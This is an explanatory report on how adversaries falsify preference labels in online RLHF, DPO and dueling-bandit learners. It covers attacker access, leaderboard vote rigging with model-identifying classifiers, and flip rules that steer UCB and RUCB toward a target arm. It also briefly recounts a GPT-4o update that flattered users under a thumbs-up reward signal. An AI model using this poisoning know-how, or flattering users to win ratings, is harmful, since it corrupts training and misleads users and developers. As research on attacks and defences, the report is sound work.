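# Adaptive label corruption in online and iterative preference learning

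## How preference learning works when the data are collected during training

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from records of which of two things somebody liked better, rather than from correct answers or grades. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, note that people often find such comparisons easier and quicker to give than ratings on a scale, which is why designers of search engines and recommender systems adopted them. Comparisons are now also commonly used to train language models.

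Many preference learning systems collect their comparisons during training. The current model produces two answers, someone picks the better one, and training on that pick updates the model before it produces the next two. An attacker who can falsify some of the picks can influence training, and one who can also watch the model change may know which picks are worth falsifying. It is unclear whether such an attack takes little effort because the attacker can watch the model, or because the way these learners choose what to compare makes them easy to mislead anyway.

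### Once round the loop

Partway through training, a language model receives a prompt, such as a request to summarise an article. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Sampling from it twice usually gives two different summaries. A labeller reads both and picks one, and the recorded choice is the preference label. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the chosen one more probable and answers like the rejected one less probable. The adjusted model generates the two answers to the next prompt.

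Online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects new comparisons of the model's own outputs during training. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the algorithm adds each comparison to a dataset and refits to all of it, so labels from the first round are still used in every later round. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead collect 64 choices on 64 prompts, adjust the model incrementally, and then move on to 64 new prompts. With this method, early labels continue to influence training through their effect on the model's parameters.

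### From hidden scores to labels

Most of the methods assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score r, and answer a beats answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If a has score 2 and b has score 1, a wins about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

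An honest labeller therefore picks the lower-scoring answer in 27% of the comparisons between a and b. Asghari and colleagues generate their training labels this way. A larger model, trained on real human feedback, scores both answers, and the simulator then picks one at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities. This makes false labels hard to identify, because a flip, which reverses one label but leaves the two answers unchanged, looks exactly like an honest but unlucky draw.

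### Two routes from labels to a model

The older route goes through a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the hidden scores. For a winner w and a loser l, training minimises −log σ(r(w) − r(l)). If the network already puts the winner ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31; if it has the loser ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly larger. Reinforcement learning then raises the average predicted score of the language model's answers, minus a penalty:

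average predicted score − β × (divergence of the policy from the reference policy)

The reference policy π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty keeps the model near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

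Their own method, DPO, removes the reward model. The best policy under the penalised objective has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each answer y by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. Solving that for the score gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only differences of scores, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

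loss = −log σ( β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) )

The parameter β sets how tightly the reference holds. With β = 0.1, the value in *GAW-PO* (2026), a score lead of 1 means that the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e^10, or about 22,000, relative to the reference. With β = 1 the factor is 2.7. (A factor of 22,000 is less wild than it sounds, because an answer's probability is a product over all its words.)

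Each DPO step weights a pair by how wrong the model currently is about it, as judged by the pair's label. At the start, when the model equals its reference, every pair has weight 0.5. Once the model ranks the better answer ahead by an implicit reward margin of 1, a true label on that pair has weight 0.27. A flipped label has weight 0.73, so it moves the model almost three times as far, in the opposite direction.

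### Fixed datasets, rounds and continuous loops

DPO began as a method for data collected beforehand, and much of current practice still uses it that way. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model family that includes a reasoning model trained on pairs for 200,000 prompts. A strong outside model wrote every winner, and a much weaker one wrote every loser. The labels depend only on which model wrote each text, and nobody compared the two. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a different model trained on a ready-made dataset from the Olmo 3 project. In such runs, the model's behavior during training does not affect which pairs it sees.

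Iterative DPO works in rounds. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain the internal features of another network, the first round uses pairs sampled from the starting model. The second round uses new pairs sampled from the model the first round produced, which also becomes the new reference policy. The second round therefore keeps the model close to a policy that includes the first round's errors. Results in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) suggest that this inheritance can matter. In its iterative DPO experiments, a planted personality trait could grow from cycle to cycle when each cycle continued from the last model, but did not grow when each cycle restarted from the original one.

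More rounds of training do not always improve a model, even without an attack. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used up to six rounds and found large gains in the early rounds and small ones later. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the win rate of standard iterative DPO fell from 28.7 in the second round to 23.4 in the third. A decline in the third round is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

As the rounds get shorter, iterative training approaches fully online training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this range with s, the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. A fixed dataset has s = ∞ and fully online training has s = 1. On a test of general instruction-following, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons, offline DPO won 53.2%, DPO with s = 10 won 81.6%, and fully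 online DPO won 83.1%. Refreshing every 10 steps therefore gave nearly all of the gain over offline DPO, and refreshing at every step added only 1.5 points. The usual explanation is coverage, meaning that offline training can be only as good as the range of answers in its data (*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, 2025). Given gains of this size, developers are unlikely to stop collecting data during training for the sake of security.

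*Ministral 3* (2026) describes released models trained with online DPO. For each prompt, the current policy generates two answers and a reward model ranks them. Because no person ranks these answers, a saboteur would need access to the reward model or the data behind it. People can still supply rankings between rounds of training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 successive generations of a chat model at Meta. Annotators ranked alternative responses, and Bradley–Terry reward models trained on those rankings guided the training of the next generation, at first through online DPO and later through another reinforcement-learning method. Real users' conversations with the new model then supplied material for the next set of rankings.

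### The dueling bandit

It is hard to prove anything about a training loop that includes a language model, so most theorems on false labels concern a much simpler setting, the dueling bandit. The learner has K options, called arms, and in each round it picks two and sees only which one won. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* with search engines in mind, where the arms are competing ranking methods.

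The usual goal is to find the Condorcet winner, the arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. This arm may not exist, because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, as *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) stresses. Such cycles cannot occur under the Bradley–Terry model, and the arm with the highest score is the Condorcet winner.

Regret measures how much the learner loses by comparing options other than the winner. If A is the winner and beats B 70% of the time and C 60%, its advantages over an even contest are 0.2 and 0.1. Each round adds the average of A's advantages over the two options compared, so comparing B with C adds 0.15, comparing A with B adds 0.1, and comparing A with itself adds nothing. Total regret is the sum over all rounds.

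To keep regret low, the learner has to stop testing weak arms, but not so early that it drops the best one after an unlucky run. It can use confidence bounds to decide when to stop. An upper confidence bound is the observed win rate plus a margin that shrinks as comparisons accumulate. In a simple algorithm from Saha and Gaillard, the learner always plays the pair with the fewest comparisons so far and permanently drops an arm once its upper bound against some rival falls below one half. Suppose there are five arms and a permitted failure probability of 5%. At round 1,000, an arm has won 30 of its 100 duels with a rival. The margin is 0.34, so the upper bound is 0.64 and the learner keeps the arm. At round 4,000, the arm has won 120 of 400. The margin is now 0.18, so the upper bound is 0.48 and the learner drops the arm.

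Zoghi and colleagues' algorithm gives a dropped arm more chance to return, because it recomputes the pool of candidates in every round and the margin of a rarely compared arm slowly grows again. Even so, it seldom compares losing arms with each other. With five arms and typical settings, their theorem guarantees with 95% probability that two arms that each lose to the winner 70% of the time will be compared with each other at most 1,500 times in the first million rounds.

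The best algorithms keep total regret on the order of the sum of (log T)/Δ over the losing arms, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the winner's advantage over the arm. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on this order, and extends the result to contests among more than two arms. The growth is logarithmic, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the bound. A learner can keep regret this low only if it judges most arms from a small number of comparisons.

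The bandit model simplifies how a language model learns from preferences. A bandit keeps a separate tally for every pair of options, while a language model produces a practically unlimited range of answers from one shared set of parameters, so a label on one summary also changes the probability of others. In both settings, however, earlier labels affect which comparisons are labeled next.

### Why a label counts twice

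In a fixed dataset, a false label distorts the fit but leaves the other pairs unchanged, including any that contradict it. When the data are collected during training, a false label also affects which pairs are collected next. Suppose false labels reduce the model's probability of producing a particular good answer from 20% to 5%. The chance that exactly one of two sampled answers is that answer falls from 32% to about 10%, so honest labellers get less than a third as many opportunities to vote for it. If a bandit algorithm permanently drops an arm, honest labellers get no further opportunities to vote for that arm.

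Collecting data during training can also correct the effects of false labels. If false labels promote a bad answer, the model produces it more often, labellers see it more often, and their honest labels lower its ranking again. A good answer that has been demoted appears less often, so an attacker who demotes good answers meets less resistance than one who promotes bad ones, at least when the pairs are sampled from the current model. Some learners instead select the comparisons whose outcomes they predict with least certainty. The system built by Asghari and colleagues does this and, with fewer than 20,000 labels, matches offline training on 200,000. Each honest label therefore has about ten times the effect, and a false label probably has more effect too.

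### Random error and chosen flips

Learners of this kind cope fairly well with labellers' mistakes. Suppose one label in ten is reversed by accident, regardless of which pair is being compared. An arm that truly wins 73% of the time then appears to win 68.4%. Its margin above 50% shrinks by a fifth, so the learner needs roughly one and a half times as many comparisons to reach the same confidence, but the order of the arms doesn't change for any error rate below one half.

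Deliberately chosen label flips can do more damage than the same number of accidental ones. Suppose 1,000 labels are spread evenly over ten pairs of arms, and the best arm won 73 of its 100 duels with the runner-up. If 24 labels (2.4%) are flipped by accident, about two or three will be on that pair, and the best arm's tally will drop to about 72. An attacker who instead flips 24 of the best arm's wins over the runner-up lowers the tally to 49, which puts the runner-up ahead.

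Work on DPO shows the same contrast. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) notes that earlier robust versions of DPO mainly address random noise or shifts in the data, and designs its own for an adversary who chooses which labels to flip. Its companion paper, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), studies log-linear policies, a simple class in which fixed features of an answer determine its probability. For these policies, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a vector that stays the same throughout training, and whose length is β times the distance between the two answers' features. With a fixed dataset, an attacker can therefore calculate the size of every shift before training begins, without observing training. This isn't possible when the data are collected during training, because most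 of the pairs don't exist beforehand.

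## What an attacker can see and change in a running loop

An attacker who cannot study the data beforehand has to learn about the loop while it runs, and how much they can see depends on their position. An annotator sees only the pairs assigned to them, while a company that runs the labelling software may see every pair and every vote.

### Who can falsify a label

Four kinds of participant can falsify labels: a paid annotator, an ordinary user who rates answers, a compromised labelling platform, and a compromised AI judge, meaning a model that ranks answers in place of a person. Companies differ in what they reveal, but the usual access looks like this:

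| | Paid annotator | Ordinary user | Labelling platform | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the answers | Own tasks only | Own chats, often one answer at a time | All | All |
| Knows the honest label | Own opinion | Own opinion | Every annotator's vote | Own scores |
| Sees other people's labels | Rarely | No | Yes | No |
| Can try the current model | If it is public | Yes, once released | If it is public | No |
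| Knows the query rule | No | No | Partly, from the stream of pairs | No |
| Knows the time of the next update | Rarely | No | Sometimes | No |
| Can change labels | Own | Own | All | All |
| Can change prompts | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | No |

If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can also compute its token probabilities, the probability it gives to each possible next word or word fragment. None of the four needs to change the text of an answer.

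Even an ordinary user, seemingly the weakest of these attackers, can determine most of a model's answer through the prompt. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) studies a user who chooses the prompt and the rating, while the model always writes the answer. This attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two supplied sentences, one of which is false, then waits for the false one and upvotes it. In the paper's experiments, such feedback changed what small open models stated as fact.

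Such an attack matters only if companies train on users' ratings, and several say that they do or may. A thumbs-down judges one answer instead of comparing two, so it isn't strictly a preference label, but a false one raises the same problem. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may use an entire conversation for training if the user rates an answer in it, even if that user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user clicks thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, which protects the user's privacy but may make it harder to notice that many suspicious ratings came from one account.

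In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it partly because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

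The episode suggests that ordinary users' ratings had enough influence to help change a widely used model, and that OpenAI's checks could miss the change. OpenAI mentions no attacker in its account, so the episode is not evidence of sabotage. We also can't tell from it how many false ratings would have had the same effect.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, collects feedback from normal use of its product. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training a model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75 and a rejected one earns −0.25. An attacker who rejects a good suggestion therefore lowers its reward by one point, and the rejection looks the same as an honest one.

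A labelling or training platform has far more access. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, imagine a customer who wants to make a language model less hateful and uploads preference data to a dishonest platform. The platform uses a hidden classifier to find pairs that involve hate speech, then reverses their labels. Reversing all the selected pairs lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. A customer with no clean run for comparison might not notice drops of that size. The experiment used a fixed dataset and a simple topic-based rule, so it did not use the platform's ability to follow training as it happens.

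A tampered AI judge receives every pair it ranks, but if its weights are fixed, its rankings can depend only on the text it is given. It therefore applies the same rule in every round. To make it respond to the learner's progress, an attacker would have to retrain it or change its instructions during the run.

### Four levels of knowledge

Suppose a service uses a dueling bandit to choose among four summarisers, A, B, C and D. A is the best and wins 70% of honest comparisons with B, but the attacker wants the bandit to choose B. For simplicity, assume the bandit draws each of the six pairs with equal probability, so 600 rounds include about 100 comparisons of A with B. To put B ahead in those comparisons, the attacker must leave A with at most 49 wins.

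An attacker who is **blind to the pair** doesn't know which summarisers are competing, so they can't use that to choose which labels to reverse. An annotator who sees the summaries but can't tell the summarisers apart is in this position. They can reverse the label by voting for the worse summary, but they don't know whether this hurts A, B or neither. Like accidental errors, blind flips put B ahead only if they reverse more than half of all labels, which here means more than 300 of the 600.

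A **pre-action attacker** may know a great deal about the learner but has to commit to a change before the learner draws the pair. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies a bandit that plays one arm at a time and receives numerical rewards. The attacker knows the full history, the probability that the learner will play each arm next, and the reward each arm would give in this round. It alters the rewards before the learner draws an arm. In the summariser example, such an attacker can arrange for A's next win over B to count as a loss, but the learner draws that pair only once in six rounds. If every arrangement counts as one unit, used or not, reversing 21 of A's wins takes about 126 units.

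A **fixed-rule attacker** sees the pair and its label and always responds in the same way. On average, reversing three in ten of A's wins over B takes 21 flips and leaves A with 49 wins, so B comes out ahead only a little more than half the time. To put B ahead about 97% of the time, the attacker has to reverse three in seven, which takes about 30 flips.

An adaptive attacker can also follow the tally and reverse only as many wins as necessary. A's honest total will usually lie between 61 and 79 wins, so the attacker will usually reverse between 12 and 30 of them, and 21 on average.

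In this example, seeing the pair accounts for most of the reduction in the corruption an attacker needs, and following the tally reduces it by a further 30%. The example leaves out the learner's reaction. Real algorithms change how often they draw each pair as results come in, and an attacker who follows the tallies can exploit this, for instance by helping to eliminate A during an unlucky run and then stopping.

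Having to commit before the learner chooses is also no disadvantage to an attacker who can predict the next pair. The simple algorithm from Saha and Gaillard always plays the pair with the fewest comparisons so far, so anyone who knows the counts can predict the next pair, apart from ties. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for linear bandits, in which an arm's average reward is a weighted sum of d features. Against a pre-action attacker with budget C, the best randomised learner limits the regret added by corruption to about √d × C. For any deterministic learner, the worst case grows as d × C, as it does against an attacker who sees the choice. With 100 features, the difference is tenfold. So how much an attacker gains from seeing the learner's choice depends partly on how the learner chooses.

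Theorists often assume the attacker knows much more than any annotator or user could. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020), the attacker knows the true value of every arm and sees both the learner's choice and the random noise in the reward. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) let the attacker observe every state the learner has passed through. They concede that this "may seem unrealistic" but want a worst-case guarantee, and they note that outsiders can sometimes infer a model's hidden parameters from its predictions. The assumption is useful for proving a defence works, since a defence that holds against an all-seeing attacker also holds against one who sees less. It is less suitable for designing an attack, because anyone outside the company running the learner may be unable to carry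 out an attack that requires its internal state.

### What the budget counts

Theorems about corruption usually limit the attacker to a budget C, but researchers count it differently. Suppose the attacker in the summariser example reverses 21 of A's wins over B. Bogunovic and colleagues count corruption only on the arms the learner chooses, which gives C = 21. Lykouris and colleagues add up the largest change the attacker has prepared for any arm in each round, whether or not the learner's draw uses it. By that count, the same 21 flips give C ≈ 126.

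Liu and colleagues show that this difference in counting is equivalent to the difference in timing. An attacker who acts after seeing the choice is equivalent to one who plans a change for every possible choice beforehand, with only the change to the actual choice counted as corruption. A guarantee that counts corruption on chosen arms therefore covers attackers who see the pair before acting. With the same C, a guarantee that counts the largest change over all arms covers only attackers who have to commit first.

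Liu and colleagues also measure corruption as a change in the average reward, so flips in opposite directions can cancel out. If one label in ten is flipped at random, A's win rate against B falls from 70% to 66%. The measured corruption is then 0.04 per comparison, although 10% of the labels were flipped.

Bose and colleagues give each data point the same fixed probability of coming from the attacker, rather than setting a total number of corrupted points. The attacker decides what a point contains but not when it arrives. One dishonest annotator among 20, with tasks assigned at random, would be in roughly this position. Over 600 rounds, the annotator would label about 30 pairs, but only about five of them would compare A with B. An attacker who had 30 flips and could choose when to use them could use all 30 on that pair.

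With language models, one label covers a whole answer. Entezami and Naseh describe an answer as a trajectory, a sequence of steps that each add a token. A budget that counts flips per trajectory counts a flipped label once whether the answers are ten words long or a thousand, so it isn't comparable with a budget that counts each corrupted step.

Percentages also have to be read carefully. In Entezami and Naseh's experiment, an attack rate of 25% means a quarter of the pairs about hate speech, not a quarter of the dataset. In one of Hillel and colleagues' experiments, the attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 training examples and chose their prompts. Adding 200 specially designed examples probably has more effect than reversing 200 labels on other people's prompts.

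### Seeing the pair in practice

Theorists assume that a post-action attacker knows which arms the learner has chosen. Researchers have tested a version of this assumption on public voting sites for AI models. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. The votes don't train the models, but a dishonest voter, like a dishonest annotator for a dueling bandit, must know which answer is the target's in order to help the target.

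The simplest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traced 64 unreleased models to ten providers by asking models on the live site "Who are you?", but could not identify another 14. This method is of little use for rigging votes, because the site discards votes when an answer reveals the model's identity.

An attacker can avoid that filter by using word counts to identify which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used 22 models and 200 prompts in each of eight categories, and collected 50 answers from every model to every prompt. It then trained a simple classifier for each prompt to separate one target model's answers from the other models' answers. With well-chosen prompts, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. Building the classifiers cost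 about $440.

Most of the attacker's effort goes into waiting for the target model to appear. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes but about 206,000 interactions with Chatbot Arena. The simulations left out defences such as bot detection. Chatbot Arena told the researchers it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

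Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier to identify the exact model that wrote an answer. After training on answers to about 4,000 prompts, it picked the right model out of 25 in 79% of cases, against 4% by chance. On real Chatbot Arena answers to prompts it had not seen, it was right in 161 of 180 cases, although these came from only three models. Identifying both models in a vote helps an attacker because the site fits all the scores together, so even a vote between two other models can move the target up or down.

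Word counts work less well on newer models when the attacker has no detector built for the particular prompt. On Arena users' prompts, Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, found that they picked out the target's answer from a pair 71% of the time for GPT-4o and 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small language model that they trained for the purpose reached 91% and 100%. (The test always included an answer from the target, which a real voter could not count on.)

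Access to a model's weights also helps an attacker tell whether it wrote an anonymous answer. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, ran each candidate open-weight model over an anonymous answer and chose the one that gave the text the highest probability. They identified the right model more than 80% of the time. For models available only through a company's interface, they generated a fresh answer and compared the two texts. This method was right roughly 40–50% of the time, which is still better than chance. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) reports that attackers can also recognise image generators, even without choosing the prompt.

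A voter can therefore often learn enough to follow a fixed rule such as "vote for the target whenever it appears". This evidence applies most directly to bandits whose arms are separate models. In online RLHF, both answers usually come from the same model, so a voter cannot tell them apart by source. An attacker can still apply a rule based on the answers' content, as Entezami and Naseh's platform does.

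### Seeing the learner in practice

Following the learner's progress is harder, because developers collect labels in batches and release models with a delay. Asghari and colleagues' system updates after every 64 choices, but products that learn from users use much larger batches. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the Tab model and collect data for the next step. At over 400 million requests a day, that is at least 25 million requests per step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports new versions of a larger coding model as often as every five hours. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, about one every ten weeks.

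Between releases, the public model stays the same whatever labels the attacker has falsified, so a user can't tell whether the flips so far have been enough or whether honest labels have cancelled them out. If the summariser service revealed nothing until all 600 rounds were over, an adaptive attacker without access to the votes would have no tally to follow and would have to use a fixed rule, which takes about 30 flips instead of 21. Batching therefore hinders annotators and users more than it hinders a compromised labelling platform, which records the votes and can keep the tally itself.

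An attacker may not be able to tell from a new release whether the label flips worked, either. Cursor tests each version of Composer and releases it only if the results are good, so an attacker who sees no change can't tell whether the flips failed or the company held the new version back. OpenAI's updates combine many separate changes, so any difference the attacker sees may have another cause.

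Developers also have a reason to keep the delay short. Cursor's engineers want feedback on the model they are training, because older data make training harder and raise the risk of over-optimising. Their users therefore use almost exactly the model that their feedback will change. A shorter delay also gives an attacker a more up-to-date view of the model.

An attacker may not need up-to-date information. In one of Min and colleagues' simulations, other users cast up to 100,000 votes that the attacker could not see, and the target's gain shrank by only about one place on average. One of their strategies worked better when the attacker kept using the original published scores instead of updating them after each vote. Old leaderboard scores remain roughly right because the models being ranked stay the same. But a model in training changes with the labels it receives, so what an attacker learned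 from the last release may no longer be true of it.

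## How a few flips can steer a dueling bandit

An attacker who falsifies labels while a dueling bandit runs can make it settle on almost any arm, and the number of flips needed grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Researchers first found this weakness in ordinary bandits, which play one arm at a time and receive a numerical reward. The attack works in both settings because a bandit with low regret soon stops testing arms that look bad, and the attacker has to corrupt feedback only while the tests continue.

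### Attacks on ordinary bandits

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) places an attacker between the learner and the environment. In each round, the attacker sees the arm the learner played and the resulting reward, and may change the reward before the learner receives it. The paper measures the attacker's effort by the total size of the changes.

An attacker can steer the learner with far less corruption by lowering the rivals' rewards than by raising the target's. Suppose a rival arm has a mean reward of 0.8, the target has a mean reward of 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner runs UCB, which always plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. The attacker subtracts 0.4 from the reward each time the learner plays the rival, and leaves the target's rewards unchanged. The rival's mean reward now appears to be 0.4.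 With the margin that Jun and colleagues use, UCB plays the rival only about 120 times in a million rounds, so the attacker changes the rewards by a total of about 50. If the attacker instead added 0.4 to the target's rewards, the learner would play the target almost every time, and the attacker would have to change the reward almost every time too, for a total near 400,000.

This simple attack works only if the attacker knows roughly how far apart the arms' average rewards are. Jun and colleagues also designed attacks that don't need this knowledge, against UCB and against ε-greedy, a learner that usually plays the arm with the best average and occasionally a random one. Their attacker tracks the averages the learner has seen and makes the smallest change that keeps another arm's average safely below the target's. In simulations with two arms, ε-greedy played the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000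 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. UCB played it in all but two of 10 million rounds under attack and in 156 without it.

If the attacker knows how long the run will last, the total corruption needed against UCB falls further, to the order of √(log T). The attacker makes a very large change early on, which keeps the rival's average too low for the learner to try it again for a long time. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that no attack on UCB can succeed with a lower order of corruption. Preference labels prevent this attack because one flip can only turn a single loss into a win, which cannot outweigh hundreds of uncorrupted labels.

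The attacker does not need to know which algorithm the learner runs. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attacker who estimates each arm's true average from the original rewards, then subtracts the estimated gap plus a margin from the reward whenever the learner plays any arm but the target. This steers any bandit algorithm with logarithmic regret, and the total change to the rewards again grows logarithmically. Against UCB, however, that total is much larger than for the attack that Jun and colleagues tailored to the algorithm. Liu and Shroff contrast their attacker with the one studied by Lykouris and colleagues, who must act before seeing which arm the learner chooses and against whom a robust bandit algorithm exists.

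Liu and Shroff also consider a learner that updates in batches, where the attacker edits the stored rewards just before each update, as a dishonest labelling platform could. In their simulations, with five arms and batches of 1,000 rounds, the attack made the learner choose the worst arm next. The changes came to less than 10% of the original rewards for ε-greedy and less than 2% for UCB, measured by the square root of the summed squares.

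All these attacks allow changes of any size. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, instead keep every loss (the reverse of a reward, so lower is better) between 0 and 1, before and after the attack. The learners they attack are designed for losses that follow no fixed distribution. The attacker fixes a rule before the first round: every arm except the target gets the maximum loss, and the target's losses stay as they are. The learner sees the losses it would see if the target really were the best arm, so its own regret guarantee helps the attacker. If its regret over T rounds grows as T^α, it plays the target in all but about T^α of them, and the total change to the losses is also about T^α. A better learner has a smaller α, so the attacker can steer it with less total change.

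The attack takes more corruption when the target's own loss is sometimes at the maximum, because raising the rivals' losses then can't put the target ahead. The attacker also has to lower the target's losses slightly, and the total corruption rises to the order of T^((1+α)/2). For a learner whose regret grows as √T, the total over a million rounds is about 1,000 in the easy case and 32,000 in the hard one, before constants. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) similarly finds that when rewards are bounded, attackers who corrupt a bandit's data before it starts must sometimes apply a constant share of the corruption to the target itself.

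An attacker does not face this problem with dueling bandits. Flipping the result of one comparison between the target arm and a rival adds a win to the target's record and removes one from the rival's. With enough flips, the attacker can always give the target the better record.

### How RUCB chooses a pair

The main attack on dueling bandits is aimed at RUCB (Relative Upper Confidence Bound), the algorithm by Zoghi and colleagues that lets a dropped arm return. Each round has four steps:

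1. For every pair of arms i and j, RUCB computes an upper bound on how often i beats j. The bound is i's share of the wins so far plus √(α ln t / N), where t is the round, N is the number of times the two have met, and α sets how much the algorithm explores. An arm's bound against itself is always ½.
2. RUCB forms a pool of possible winners, which contains every arm whose bound is at least ½ against every rival.
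3. It picks a champion from the pool. If only one arm is left, that arm is the champion and becomes the current favourite. If there are several, the favourite is champion half the time and the others share the other half. If the pool is empty, RUCB picks any arm at random.
4. As the champion's opponent, RUCB picks the arm with the highest upper bound against it. It then compares the two and records the result.

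An arm leaves the pool as soon as its record against any one rival is bad enough, however well it does against the rest. This rule suits a search for the Condorcet winner, which by definition loses to no other arm, but it also lets an attacker eliminate the best arm by falsifying its record against a single rival.

RUCB can also choose the champion as its own opponent, once every rival's bound against the champion has fallen below ½ and the champion's bound against itself is the highest. Comparing an arm with itself yields no information, so RUCB avoids it until the bounds indicate with confidence that the champion beats every rival. After that, RUCB mostly compares the champion with itself, since comparing the best arm with itself adds no regret.

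### Flipping only the target's comparisons

Lyu, Yang and colleagues, in *Dueling Bandit*, give the attacker a simple rule. The attacker intervenes only when the target arm is compared with a different arm. It then tosses a biased coin that favours the target with a chosen probability above ½, such as 0.75, and flips the label if the label disagrees with the coin.

Lyu and colleagues call their attacker adaptive because it reacts to the chosen pair. Their attack model lets it see each pair and its true label and use everything observed so far. But its rule doesn't use the tallies, the confidence bounds or the round number, and doesn't require the arms' true win rates. In this report's terms, it is a fixed-rule attacker. The learner's state affects the number of flips only because RUCB uses it to decide which pairs to compare.

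The proof begins with the same observation that Ma and Zhou make about ordinary bandits. RUCB receives the same labels it would receive from honest labellers if the target beat every other arm 75% of the time. The target would then be the Condorcet winner, which RUCB finds efficiently. Under the attack, RUCB's assumption that a Condorcet winner exists holds even if the real preferences form a cycle with no overall winner.

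As a rival is repeatedly compared with the target, its recorded win rate against the target settles near 25% and its margin shrinks. After enough comparisons, its upper bound is very likely below ½, even with the largest margin that RUCB would allow at the end of the run. The rival is then out of the pool, so it can't be champion. It can't be the target's opponent either, because the target's bound against itself is higher. The two are never compared again during the run, so the rival's record against the target stays the same and the attacker needs no more flips for that rival. The required number of comparisons per rival grows as ln T, and there are K − 1 rivals, so the total number of flips is of order K ln T.

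RUCB also spends some rounds on the other pairs, which the attacker leaves alone. Zoghi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons between any two losing arms also grows at most as ln T. Since there are about K²/2 pairs, Lyu and colleagues conclude that RUCB compares the target with itself in all but O(K² ln T) rounds. This bound is probably loose for long runs, because Zoghi and colleagues also prove a sharper regret bound in which the part that grows with T is only of order K ln T.

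The attack depends little on the details of RUCB. If regret is zero only when the best arm is compared with itself, any dueling bandit with logarithmic regret must compare the apparent winner with itself in all but a logarithmic number of rounds. If the attacker makes the target the apparent winner, the same rule should work with a similar number of flips. A learner can't easily avoid this by settling on a winner sooner, because no algorithm can improve on logarithmic regret. Testing losing arms more often would force the attacker to flip more labels, but the extra tests would add regret even when there was no attack.

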